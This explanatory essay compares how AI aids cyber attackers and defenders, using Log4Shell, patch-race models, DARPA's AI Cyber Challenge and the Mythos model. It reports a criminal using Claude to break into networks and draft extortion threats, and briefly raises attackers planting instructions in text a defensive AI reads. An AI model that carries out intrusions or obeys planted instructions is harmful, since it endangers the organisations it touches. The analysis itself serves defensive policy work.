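# Does AI favor cyber attackers or defenders? What security analysts argue, and what it implies for known and unknown software flaws

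## The two disputes and the terms they use

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make a computer do what its owner does not allow. By 2026, AI models could find flaws in large programs, write code to exploit them, and help people repair them. Security analysts disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from this. They also disagree about which flaws AI will make most harmful: zero-days, which nobody has reported to the software's maintainers, or n-days, which are public and have a fix that many owners have not installed.

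The two questions are related. If most harm comes through known flaws (n-days), defenders gain most from anything that helps them install fixes faster, and AI that only finds more flaws may add to their backlog. If most harm comes through unknown flaws (zero-days), it matters more who finds a flaw first and how far an intruder can get into a system when no fix is available.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022) was an early attempt to quantify how AI affects attackers and defenders. Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson, then fellows at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), built simple mathematical models and found that defenders lose most of their time installing fixes, not writing them. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) is by Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google; Gadi Evron, a security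 researcher; and Bruce Schneier, a security writer who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School. They expect attackers to gain first, with automated repair perhaps following. Both works are mainly about attack versus defense. Neither compares the total harm from n-days with the total harm from zero-days, so any position attributed to them on that question is an inference.

### One flaw from start to finish: Log4Shell

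Log4j is a free Java library that thousands of programs use to record their activity in logs. In July 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a feature that let the library look up data on other servers while it wrote a log entry. The feature had no protection against servers controlled by an attacker. Anyone who could get a specially written line of text into a log could make the server that wrote the log fetch a program from the attacker's machine and run it. One way to do this was to send the text to a website in the field that identifies the visitor's browser. Code that uses a flaw in this way to gain access or control is called an exploit, and this one was hardly longer than a web address.

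A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so no fix exists. The flaw later named Log4Shell was a zero-day for eight years.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) gives the fullest timeline of what followed. The Board was a US government body that included members from industry, and Adkins was its deputy chair. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba emailed the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, with a description of the flaw and a working demonstration. Apache then began patch development, which means writing and releasing a fix. A maintainer does this once for all users. Apache's programmers worked in public, posting proposed repairs from 29 November and adding the fix to the public source code on 5 December, but they had not yet released a finished version or a warning.

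Outsiders, including the Chinese security company BoundaryX, made the flaw public on 9 December. BoundaryX posted a partly redacted image of an exploit. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, had discovered the flaw by studying Apache's trial version of the repaired library, but could not confirm this. Finding a flaw by comparing software before and after a fix is called patch diffing. Apache rushed out an official release on 10 December. Lohn and Jackson give a short account more favorable to the defenders, in which Apache announced the flaw on 9 December with a patch already available.

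After the release, Log4Shell was an n-day, a publicly disclosed vulnerability that remains open wherever an owner has not installed the fix. Patch deployment means installing the fix on each affected machine, and every owner has to do it separately. It was unusually hard for Log4Shell because nobody had a list of the programs that contained Log4j. Owners also had to patch more than once, because the first release still left some configurations open, according to Cisco's threat research group, Cisco Talos (2021). The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on a given system. The repaired code had been public since 5 December, so the gap was at least five days for anyone who waited for Apache's official release. For many owners it lasted months, and the Board expected some vulnerable copies to remain for a decade or longer.

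The first recorded attempts to use the flaw came before its disclosure. Graham-Cumming and Martinho, in *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure*, found three on 1 December in the records of Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic for its customers, and Cisco Talos saw activity from 2 December. These may not have been attacks. The Board cited one company's judgment that the traffic on those two days looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration, and it found no other confirmed use before 9 December, even with access to classified information. Cloudflare logged the next attempt nine minutes after a tweet disclosed the flaw, before the fixed version had been officially released, and within five days it was seeing 400 attempts a second.

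Whether the attacks of that first day count as zero-day attacks depends on the definition. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) defines a zero-day as a flaw its maintainers don't know about, so Log4Shell stopped being one on 24 November. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines it as a flaw with no available fix, so Log4Shell remained one until 10 December. By the NCSC's definition, Log4Shell was exploited both while it was a zero-day and afterwards, but far more often afterwards. The cryptocurrency miners, botnets and ransomware that investigators later traced to it mostly reached machines whose owners could have updated them.

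### The offense-defense balance

The idea that a technology can favor attack or defense comes from the study of war. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked when a state can make itself safer without making its neighbors less safe, and argued that the answer depends partly on whether offense or defense has the advantage. He defined offense as having the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. He then separated two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack. The answer affects arms races. The second is whether a state does better to strike or to wait with the forces it already has, which affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

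Writers on computer security borrowed the term and used it more broadly. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists the meanings they have given it: how tempting it is to attack, what each side spends, how much damage results, how much a weak country can threaten a strong one, and even the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords. Even for spending, which seems the easiest of these to measure, published estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by six orders of magnitude.

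These measures can give different results for the same event. In the Log4Shell case, an attempt cost next to nothing, while one US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The attackers were far ahead on cost and on the 400 attempts a second, but the defenders did better on damage than they had feared. In its July 2022 review, the Cyber Safety Review Board said it knew of no significant Log4Shell attack on critical infrastructure and had found less exploitation than many experts had predicted. It added that nobody collects reliable figures, so the finding about damage is the least certain of the three.

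However, Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, according to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center based on the work of the scholar Rebecca Slayton. That alone does not make the operation a failure for the attackers. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton argues that the balance should include what an operation is worth to each side as well as what it costs, and a government may willingly spend more than its rival loses in order to delay that rival's nuclear program.

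Lohn gathered nine standard arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Some nearly mirror each other. For example, an attacker needs to succeed only once, but must also get through every layer of defense. He concluded that AI will help offense in some respects and defense in others, that there is no single verdict, and that the useful question is which way AI shifts the current balance. Adkins and colleagues make claims about both the current balance (attackers have long been ahead) and the shift (AI threatens to tip the scales completely), and a critic could accept either claim without the other.

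### The case that n-days matter most

An attacker who has the old and new versions of a program can see which parts changed and work backward to the flaw that the changes fix. Xiao and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe n-days as "in some ways" the more dangerous kind because the patch is a roadmap to the bug. The attacker can also test an exploit on both versions. If it works on the old one and fails on the new one, it has hit the right flaw. This work requires no original ideas, but it did require skill in reading compiled programs. Few people had that skill, which gave owners time to install fixes. WannaCry, for example, the malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from recent fixes within hours.

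Attackers have many targets because one exploit works against every owner who has not yet updated. Some owners can hardly update, because medical devices and industrial control systems often have fixed maintenance windows or depend on the manufacturer for every software change.

Elze (2026), who writes for the security firm TrustedSec, bases his argument in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* on how break-ins happen. He points out that ransomware crews need access and do not care whether the method is elegant. They buy passwords, trick employees, or use a known flaw in an internet-facing machine. A flaw matters to them only if they can reach it for what they are willing to spend, and most flaws fail that test. He argues that AI shortens the time between the publication of a reachable flaw and a usable attack, which makes n-days and slow patching more dangerous. He grants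 that zero-days matter, but he does not think they are why most defenders are losing.

Many break-ins begin with a stolen password, which is neither an n-day nor a zero-day. This shows that zero-days account for a small share of break-ins, but not that n-days account for a large one. Elze's argument also depends on which methods attackers have so far found cheapest, and AI may change that.

### The case that zero-days matter most

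An organization that installs every fix within the hour blocks most n-day attacks but is still exposed to flaws that have no fix. Until recently, few people could find serious flaws in well-tested software, which limited this risk. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (March 2026), Thomas and Erin Ptacek predicted that this would change within months, and that a substantial part of high-impact vulnerability research, maybe most of it, would consist of pointing an AI agent at a program's source code and typing "find me zero days". Willison (2026), in a note with the same title, explains that agents are good at this because they combine built-in knowledge with pattern matching and brute force.

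Niels Provos has hunted for software flaws for thirty years. In *The day after the zero-days* (Provos, 2026), he recounts that in 1998 he wrote networking code for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for careful review, and left in an error that could crash the machine. The error remained there for 27 years until Mythos found it. Provos then found it again using his own free software and several other models, including GLM 5.1, whose weights anyone can download. He estimates that such an audit costs tens to low hundreds of dollars. The bug causes a crash but does not give an attacker control, so the episode is better evidence of the cost of finding flaws than of the cost of breaking in.

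Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, gives a more general reason to worry about easily available expertise. He argues that people used to learn professional norms during the years of training that made them able to do damage, and that AI provides the ability without the norms. He does not distinguish between kinds of flaw. Unskilled attackers have long used tools that others wrote, often for known flaws, so his argument supports the zero-day view only to the extent that AI also lets them find new flaws.

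Defenders can run the same search. Provos assumes that both sides have equal tools, but he still doubts that defenders can win by finding and patching flaws, because the number found now grows with spending on AI while owners install fixes no faster. Every flaw that a defender finds and repairs also becomes an n-day for whoever is slow to update, so a surge in discoveries worsens both problems. His remedy is a set of controls that work whether or not anyone knows of the flaw, such as blocking servers from opening connections to the outside. By his account, every Log4Shell break-in that mattered depended on such a connection, so a server that blocked them would have been much safer both before and after the fix. If he is right, a well-run organization that built those controls beforehand is less helpless against a zero-day than the definition suggests.

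The NCSC linked the two dangers to different attackers. In May 2025 it forecast that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume of attacks on systems without updates, and was "highly likely" to improve zero-day discovery for skilled groups able to adapt AI models or build their own. Provos's result with a downloadable model suggests that the second group may be larger than the NCSC assumed, though Provos is not a novice. If the forecast holds, most victims could be attacked through n-days, while the most serious intrusions could use zero-days. Analysts who count victims would then disagree with those who weigh the damage to each one.

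## Lohn and Jackson: installing patches is the bottleneck

The harm n-days do depends partly on how long machines stay unpatched once attackers have a working exploit. In 2022, Lohn and Jackson tried to quantify that period in a policy report and a technical companion containing the mathematics. They wanted to know whether AI would matter most in writing exploits, writing patches or installing patches. They hoped that people who disagreed with the results would have to say which assumption they disagreed with. They did not offer the results as forecasts.

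### The race after disclosure

The model follows a typical flaw from the day it becomes public. A machine is exposed if an exploit exists and its owner has not installed a patch, so:

exposed share on day t = P(an exploit exists by day t) × P(a machine is unpatched on day t)

Lohn and Jackson fitted a curve to historical data for each of the three delays involved.

Vendors have already written a patch for about 78% of flaws by the time the flaws become public. For the other 22%, the chance that a patch exists t days after disclosure is 1 − e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57). This is a Weibull distribution, commonly used for waiting times, with a time scale of 18.2 days and a shape of 0.57. A shape below 1 means that the longer a flaw has gone without a patch, the less likely the vendor is to produce one on any given day. Half of these late patches arrive within ten days.

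Once a patch exists, the share of machines that have installed it after t days is 1 − e^(−t/144). The average wait is 144 days, and half of all machines take 100 days or more. The estimate comes from data that Antonio Nappa and colleagues published in 2015.

In Lohn and Jackson's model, the chance that someone has written an exploit for a flaw by day t is 0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t), which means about half of all flaws have one by day 50. The data came from ExploitDB, a public collection of exploits. A private exploit developer's records fit nearly the same curve. The formula works only for about the first year, because it peaks at 80% around day 442 and then declines, even though exploits do not disappear.

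Owners can't install a patch until it exists, so the time to create it and the time to install it add up. Exposure starts low because few exploits exist yet, peaks at 41% on day 55, and falls to 8.5% after a year as more owners install the patch.

### What happens if AI speeds up each step

By these formulas, 62% of flaws have an exploit on day 100 and 60% of machines are still unpatched. Multiplying the two gives an exposed share of 37%. If vendors wrote every patch instantly, the unpatched share would drop only to 50%, because owners would still be slow to install patches, and the exposed share would be 31%. The table shows the main cases, recomputed from the published parameters.

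| Change | Machines exposed on day 100 |
|---|---|
| None (historical delays) | 37% |
| Vendors write patches instantly | 31% |
| Owners install patches five times faster | 10% |
| Attackers write exploits instantly | 60% |
| Exploits and patches are both instant | 50% |
| Exploits are instant, installation is five times faster | 15% |

Installing patches five times faster protects far more machines than writing them instantly. Even if attackers could write exploits instantly, faster installation would leave fewer machines exposed than the historical delays do with slowly written exploits. If AI makes writing both exploits and patches instant, attackers gain the advantage, because they can use an exploit as soon as it is written, while defenders still have to install the patch on every machine.

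The policy report misstates the effect of faster installation. It says a fivefold speedup would decrease the number of exposed computers on day 100 "by 400 percent", and CSET's one-page summary, *Cyber Swords or Shields?*, repeats the figure. The number cannot fall by more than 100%. The parameters imply a fall to about a quarter of the original level, so Lohn and Jackson probably divided the old figure by the new one. The error also inflates the report's comparison with instant patch writing, whose benefit it puts at 20%, "twenty times less". Measured the same way, faster installation reduces the number of exposed computers by 74% and instant patch writing reduces it by 17%. Faster installation is therefore a little over four times as effective, which is still a large difference.

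*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) supports the point about equal speedups with a different kind of model. It treats unpatched flaws as a queue that grows when someone discovers a flaw and shrinks when someone patches or exploits one. In this model, speeding up attack and defense by the same factor can still raise the rate of successful exploits.

The historical row probably underestimates attackers in 2026, since Anthropic's Mythos can turn some recent fixes into exploits within hours. The instant rows are too pessimistic because they assume that every flaw gets an exploit, and many never have. The installation data are also old, and Lohn and Jackson note that owners had been getting faster at installing patches. Current exposure could be higher or lower than the 37%. These errors affect the ranking of the remedies much less, because it depends mainly on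 patches taking longer to install than to write.

### Faster tools and more creative tools

The race model begins with a flaw somebody has already found. Lohn and Jackson modeled the search for flaws separately, with the equation R = C × t^(−α). R is the number of new flaws a searcher finds per week after t weeks, C is the initial rate, and α describes how quickly the rate falls.

The total number of bugs found approaches a limit only if α is above 1. Fuzzers, programs that feed software random inputs until it fails, have values between 2 and 4. Lohn and Jackson estimate that one fuzzer in the underlying research found about 36 distinct bugs in the video software FFmpeg in 18 days. With an α of 3, the value they use for fuzzers, it would find only about 43 in total if it ran forever.

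When α is below 1, the total number of flaws found keeps growing. People who hunt for bugs for pay have a combined α of about 0.4. If they find ten flaws in the first week, they still find more than one a week after a year, and one every two weeks after ten years. Lohn and Jackson also imagined an AI that starts at the same pace but has an α of 0.04. It would still find about five a week after a year.

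This is why they welcomed tools that merely work faster. A fast fuzzer lets a vendor find most of the flaws the tool can detect before the product goes on sale, when repairs cost little and no customer has to install anything. They feared tools that are more creative, in the sense of a low α, because those keep finding flaws long after the product is in use, and each flaw then needs a patch that is slow to be installed. They advised funders to aim for speed and avoid creativity.

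That advice is outdated because AI models now find flaws that people missed for decades, and a defender who declines to use them does not stop an attacker from doing so. The equation also has no upper limit when α is below 1, whereas real software contains a finite number of flaws, as Lohn and Jackson acknowledge. But their worry still applies if flaws are found faster than patches are installed, which is the problem Provos describes. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that AI discovery will eventually favor defense, but that 2026 and 2027 will be difficult because patches roll out slowly.

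### What the race leaves out

The race model starts counting when a flaw becomes public. Its results therefore leave out an attacker who secretly used the flaw for a year beforehand, and the exposed share on day zero is zero by construction. The model supports fast installation as a remedy for n-days, but it cannot show that n-days do more harm than zero-days, because it omits most of the harm that zero-days do.

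The calculation also covers only the 22% of flaws that become public before a patch exists. Including the other 78% strengthens the case for faster installation. Vendors have already finished those patches by the time the flaws become public, so writing patches faster would not help. If attackers take equally long to exploit both groups, average exposure on day 100 is about 32%. Writing patches instantly would lower it to 31%, and installing them five times faster would lower it to about 4%.

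A more troublesome assumption is that the timing of patches doesn't affect the timing of exploits. Lohn and Jackson's policy report mentions patch diffing, in which attackers study a patch to learn how to write the exploit, but the equations don't include it. When attackers work this way, releasing a patch sooner also starts the attack sooner. In the extreme case, the row where patches and exploits are both instant, exposure is 50% instead of the 31% with instant patches alone.

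*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) includes this dependence. In its game between attackers and defenders, an attacker can either exploit a flaw it found itself or study a patch that the vendor has shipped. Attackers rely on shipped patches most when owners install them slowly, and stop using them when owners install them quickly enough. Accounting for this dependence therefore weakens the case for writing patches faster and strengthens the case for installing them faster.

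Installing patches quickly does not stop every attack, because a patch for one flaw can lead attackers to a similar flaw that has no patch yet (a zero-day). Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe a case from that summer involving SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing software. Within days of Microsoft announcing a patch for one flaw, Chinese state hackers were attacking through a similar, unpatched one. Owners who had installed the update immediately were still vulnerable.

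Installation may also stop being the bottleneck once it improves. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models how the number of active attackers changes over the life of a flaw. In one version of the model, defenders keep control only if they both discover and patch flaws faster than attackers multiply. In a numerical example, AI speeds up patching so much that discovery becomes the limiting step, and the number of exploits then grows without bound. With a fixed budget, the model's best strategy is to balance spending between discovery and patching. Lohn and Jackson's advice to put installation first is strongest while installation remains as slow as in their data.

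### Organizations that were once too obscure to attack

An average wait of 144 days includes both phones that update overnight and factory controllers that nobody has touched in six years. Halving the average by making phones update faster would not get the factory controllers patched any sooner.

Lohn and Jackson's work on phishing suggests why owners who are slow to install patches may face more attacks. They found that a few convincing messages work best against any one target, and a person can write that many without AI. AI would therefore mainly let attackers extend tailored campaigns to organizations that were once too obscure to be worth the effort.

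Benjamin Murphy, of Harvard Law School, and Twm Stone, an independent researcher, apply the same reasoning to cyberattacks in general. They use the term "trailing-edge" for organizations that run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. They argue that many trailing-edge firms have escaped attack so far because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. If AI does most of the work of an attack, a small firm becomes worth attacking even when the profit would not have covered the cost of a person's time.

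Their main example is the credit reporting company Equifax, which shows how little the speed of patch writing can matter. In March 2017, the maintainers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw and its fix. The US government warned Equifax, which circulated the warning internally and patched most of its systems within days. It missed one old web application because it relied on employees to remember which software ran where. Attackers entered through that application in May and stayed for 76 days, taking records on about 148 million Americans. An internal audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a proper inventory, but Equifax had done neither.

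Murphy and Stone think an AI system that continuously lists a company's machines and software would probably have found the forgotten application. They doubt that trailing-edge organizations will adopt such systems quickly, because each has its own mix of old equipment, and connecting a new tool to it takes money and staff. Some owners also have no patch to install until a manufacturer supplies one. The fix for Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, was simple, but owners of industrial controllers and network equipment had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its own product, and some manufacturers had gone out of business. The single installation step that Lohn and Jackson describe can therefore include several rounds of patch writing by different companies.

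Murphy and Stone's evidence on slow patching is better than their evidence on what attackers will do next. The survey and the Equifax investigation describe real delays, but Murphy and Stone only infer that a shortage of skilled attackers has protected small firms, based on how many vulnerable firms nobody has attacked. Even if they are right, attackers who need less skill could use stolen passwords as easily as n-days. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, make a similar distinction between owners. They expect defense to win eventually on phones and browsers, which are easy to patch, but say cars, transformers and old banking systems may face years of attacks.

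### Why Lohn came to reject a single verdict

By 2025 Lohn had moved from asking which step in the patching race is slowest to a broader question, and he no longer expected a single answer. Two of the arguments he examined help explain why.

Updates are slow to be installed partly because defenders need them to be reliable. An attacker whose program crashes can usually try again, although the failure may reveal the attacker's methods. A faulty update can disable a hospital's computers. In 2024 one from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted businesses around the world, and events like that make administrators wait. Lohn therefore sees more to gain from AI that tests updates than from AI that writes them. Where updates wait because an organization is short of staff, a dependable AI system that needs little supervision could speed up the work. Predicting how an update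 will affect an unusual network may need AI as good as a human expert. Even then, owners can restart some machines only rarely, so they would also need ways to patch software while it runs.

Defenders also have the advantage of choosing which programs to run, which machines can reach each other, and what to keep off the internet. Most organizations do this badly because they cannot afford experts. Lohn suggests that if expert-level AI became widely available, small organizations might become harder to break into than large ones, because they have fewer systems to defend. Murphy and Stone would answer that the AI also has to be installed, by the same people who are behind on their updates. The disagreement is mostly about how much an organization must do for itself before AI can help it.

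Better defenses would also change which flaws attackers use. Against a well-defended target, known tools tend to fail and attackers need more zero-days. Lohn thinks defensive AI might make known flaws less of a problem while attackers who can discover new ones remain dangerous. He does not estimate the harm from either. But installing patches faster, as Lohn and Jackson recommended in 2022, could leave zero-days responsible for a larger share of the remaining damage, even as total damage fell.

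More attacks do not necessarily lead to more break-ins. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that a thousand copies of the same worm usually all fail or all succeed against a given target, because they all try the same thing. AI could make the attempts independent. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, whereas a hundred identical ones still have about a 1% chance. But every extra attempt also gives the defender another chance to notice the attack, trace the attacker and shut down their servers.

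Caleb Withers is more willing than Lohn to say which side AI favors. In *Tipping the Scales*, a 2025 report for the Washington think tank CNAS, he finds that AI has so far helped defenders respond to new threats at scale, but that more autonomous systems could shift the advantage to attackers. His forecast is compatible with Lohn's list of opposing effects, since one effect can outweigh the others for a time.

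Jenny Jun, then also at CSET, argues in *How Will AI Change Cyber Operations?* (2024) that AI will mostly change which targets are exploitable, and that the search for an overall winner is a distraction. A tool that finds flaws helps the defender if the developer runs it before release, but it helps the attacker if it finds a flaw in a product that customers already depend on and will take months to patch. Government policy also matters, because some states keep the flaws they learn about for their own use and others report more of them for repair. AI could therefore favor defense on average while hospitals with old equipment become easier to attack every year.

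## Adkins, Evron and Schneier: attackers gain first, automated repair may follow

Lohn and Jun doubt that AI will favor one side in every area. Adkins, Evron and Schneier think the advantage will shift over time, and their October 2025 essay argues that attackers will gain first and defenders may recover later. They are much surer of the first claim than the second. They say automated attacks are already happening, but call their account of the defenders' recovery speculation.

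### How the argument works

Someone breaking into an organization surveys its network, gets in, steals passwords to reach more machines, hides from security software, and finally copies data or demands money. The essay starts from the premise that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating other software) now automate important parts of this sequence and can link them together. In the clearest example, a criminal whom Anthropic stopped in 2025 used its model Claude to survey networks, break in and collect passwords, and also to decide which data to steal, how much money to demand and how to word the threats.

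Adkins and colleagues add that an AI agent can be dangerous without matching a human expert. It only has to excel in any one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, although they expect AI to excel in all four eventually. If an agent with mediocre skills attacked ten thousand companies in one night, it would still threaten the worst defended of them.

If both premises hold, average criminals can get abilities that few people used to have, and defenders lose time they had counted on. Adkins and colleagues write that defenders have assumed they have time to patch after a flaw becomes known, or that keeping the details secret will hold attackers back, but "this is no longer the case." They cite researchers who quickly reproduced hundreds of flaws from public information in September 2025. That is good evidence that exploits arrive sooner, but patching within a week can still help because many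 published flaws never get an exploit.

Adkins, Evron and Schneier are more cautious about zero-days. They write that research into new flaws "could potentially" take place during an operation instead of months in advance. Attackers now usually have to find or buy a zero-day beforehand, for software they expect to encounter. An AI agent that did the research during an attack could look for flaws in any unusual program it found on the network, so obscure software would give its owner less protection. None of their examples shows an attacker doing this. The criminals they describe used AI to run attacks, while the new flaws came from people working for defenders, such as the company XBOW, whose AI reported over 1,000 of them through HackerOne, a platform that pays outsiders for such reports.

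### The 54 "new" vulnerabilities

Adkins and colleagues also write that seven teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found "54 new vulnerabilities in a target system" in four hours of computing. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the competition from 2023 to 2025 to develop AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help.

The organizers had planted all 54 of these flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the final contained 63 planted flaws and that the teams also found 18 real ones, including one that the software's maintainers found and fixed at about the same time. The planted flaws were new to the contestants but mostly of familiar types. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition, reports that the organizers wrote most of them by hand, using historical n-days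 as inspiration. Only the 18 real flaws are direct evidence that the systems could find zero-days.

The four-hour figure is also misleading. Cybersecurity Dive likewise reported that each team received four hours of cloud computing. But Zhang and colleagues, who had the organizers' database, found that the systems ran for about 143 hours, or six days. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The "target system" was 53 separate challenges built from real programs.

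The repair results matter more for the essay's argument. The teams patched 43 of the 63 planted flaws (68%), or 80% of those they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had patched 25%. A patch took 45 minutes on average. The teams also supplied 11 patches for the real flaws, all in Java programs and none in C.

DARPA gives an average cost of $152 per task, but not every task produced a patch. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a successful task could be a proof that a flaw existed, a patch, a judgment on someone else's bug report, or a correct grouping of these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found, including the repairs and the work duplicated among the seven teams. That is still cheap for a serious flaw, since rewards for reporting one can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

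The competition therefore supports the essay's case for possible gains in defense at least as well as its warnings about attack. But the systems only had to submit patches, not install them on anyone's machines, and Lohn and Jackson found installation to be the bottleneck.

### Four phases of recovery

Adkins and colleagues describe four overlapping developments that could help defenders. The earliest is better tools for people who look for flaws. Tools such as IDA Pro let many more people work out what a compiled program does, which had been slow manual labor, and AI could do the same for finding flaws. Better tools alone would not remove zero-days before release or close the patch gap. When a researcher finds a flaw in a product already on sale, customers have another patch to install.

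The next development is VulnOps (vulnerability operations), in which an organization would search for flaws continuously with repeatable automated tools instead of relying on occasional tests by specialists. This would shorten the life of zero-days in software already in use, but it would close the patch gap only if the organization also automated the repairs.

In the third phase, which they call continuous discovery and continuous repair, developers make finding and fixing flaws part of the process that tests every change to a program. This removes zero-days before release, and customers have nothing to install. Google now does something similar with its Chrome browser. Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* describes one agent that writes several possible patches, another that picks the best, and a third that writes tests, all before a human reviews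 the result. Google's tools also check new code every 24 hours, and in May 2026 they stopped over 20 flaws from reaching users.

When a flaw has already reached users, Chrome applies the fix only after the user restarts the browser, and people put that off because it interrupts their work. Google is testing automatic restarts at times when users are less likely to mind, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). Even a company that can write patches quickly and send them straight to its users still has a patch gap.

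AI can also make some zero-days harmless without finding them. Google DeepMind's (2025) repair agent, CodeMender, added annotations to part of libwebp, a widely used image library. The annotations make the compiler insert checks against reading or writing past the end of a block of memory. A few years earlier, attackers had used a flaw of this type in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner clicking on anything.

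The last phase is the self-healing network, in which organizations would find and patch flaws in the software they run, including software they bought, without waiting for the vendor. Of the four phases, this one would do the most to close the patch gap, because it would shorten both the wait for a patch and the wait to install it. It could also remove a zero-day from an organization's own copy of a product, but other customers would remain exposed if the organization didn't share its discovery.

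### Patching without the vendor

Adkins and colleagues acknowledge, but do not solve, the problems of correctness, compatibility and liability that arise when customers patch other companies' products. A bad patch can leave the hole open or stop the program from working, and customers usually lack the vendor's source code and tests. When Google described CodeMender, its automated repair tool, its researchers still reviewed every patch before sending it to a project's maintainers, SecurityBrief US reported. A self-healing network would have to work without most of that review, or people would again slow down repairs.

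In his CSO essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), Schneier suggests having AI test each patch for compatibility on a simulated twin of the customer's system. An accurate twin would catch many incompatibilities, but the old and unusual systems that most need patching are also the hardest to copy accurately. A compatible patch can also cause problems later, because the vendor's next update will be written for the original code, not the customer's altered version.

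Better testing would not settle who is responsible when a hospital's AI changes a vendor's program and a machine fails. Vendors currently decide when to release security patches, and Schneier thinks license agreements would have to change before customers could patch for themselves. He calls this a matter of policy, not technology. In *How AI can boost defenders*, an interview edited by Rosenblatt (2026), he said that a vendor would not like a customer modifying a big product every other day because the customer's AI advised it.

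Where patching is impossible, he suggests an AI filter that blocks malicious inputs before they reach the vulnerable program. The filter needs much less cooperation from the vendor than a patch does, and it could stop some attacks on both n-days and zero-days. But the flaw remains, so an attacker who gets past the filter can still exploit it.

### Schneier's forecasts in 2026

In the February interview, Schneier expected attackers to benefit in the short term because so much old code is vulnerable and because bureaucracy and procurement rules don't slow them down. He expected defenders to benefit more in the long term because attackers already work at computer speed, which leaves defenders more to gain from automation, and because a flaw they fix is gone forever.

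His CSO essay of 2 April is deliberately optimistic, but it names five unknowns on which the outcome depends:

- how well AI will find flaws in commercial programs without seeing the source code
- how good it will become at writing secure code
- how quickly it can produce reliable patches, and how quickly customers can install them
- how many flaws there are, how hard they are to find, and how well attackers coordinate
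- whether attackers can manipulate the defenders' AI

The third combines the two delays that Lohn and Jackson separated. Schneier is less confident that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because a patch requires testing and a broader understanding of the program. The last is a particular problem for the self-healing network, because an AI with permission to change every machine in a company is a valuable target, and Schneier doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent attackers from planting instructions in the material an AI reads.

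If defense goes well, Schneier expects AI to clear out the obvious flaws first, making the remaining zero-days more valuable. Attackers might use them sparingly to avoid detection, or against many targets at once to make money before a patch appears. Lohn made a similar point about well-defended targets. Schneier does not say that zero-days would do more harm than n-days overall. He also expects attackers to turn to tricking people and stealing passwords.

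Later in April, Schneier was more guarded about the evidence. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), he and David Lie pointed out that Anthropic had not revealed how often its Mythos model mistook sound code for flawed code. They also argued that such models work best on the kinds of software they were trained on, such as browsers and popular open-source programs, and less well on less familiar systems, such as medical devices and industrial controllers. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the missing expertise, while the companies with early access to Mythos might not have it.

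Schneier and Raghavan sort systems by how easily their flaws can be found, confirmed and patched. Flaws in an ordinary web application may be hard to find, but its operator can confirm and patch them quickly. Flaws in household appliances and industrial equipment are often easy to find and confirm but hard or impossible to patch, so they recommend putting these machines behind a strict, frequently updated firewall. In a cloud platform made of thousands of interacting services, it is hard to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. For these platforms, they recommend giving each component only the access it needs. They reject the idea that AI creates a permanent imbalance and forecast that defense will win "eventually, probably."

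In May, Schneier wrote in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that finding and exploiting flaws seemed easier than finding and fixing them, but he expected defenders to have the advantage eventually. In June the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's model Fable, and the company shut off access for everyone. Schneier argued in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) that a ban could only delay the problem, because other leading models were no more than a few months behind and open ones less than a year. If those estimates are right, any head start for defenders is far shorter than the life of a car or a factory controller.

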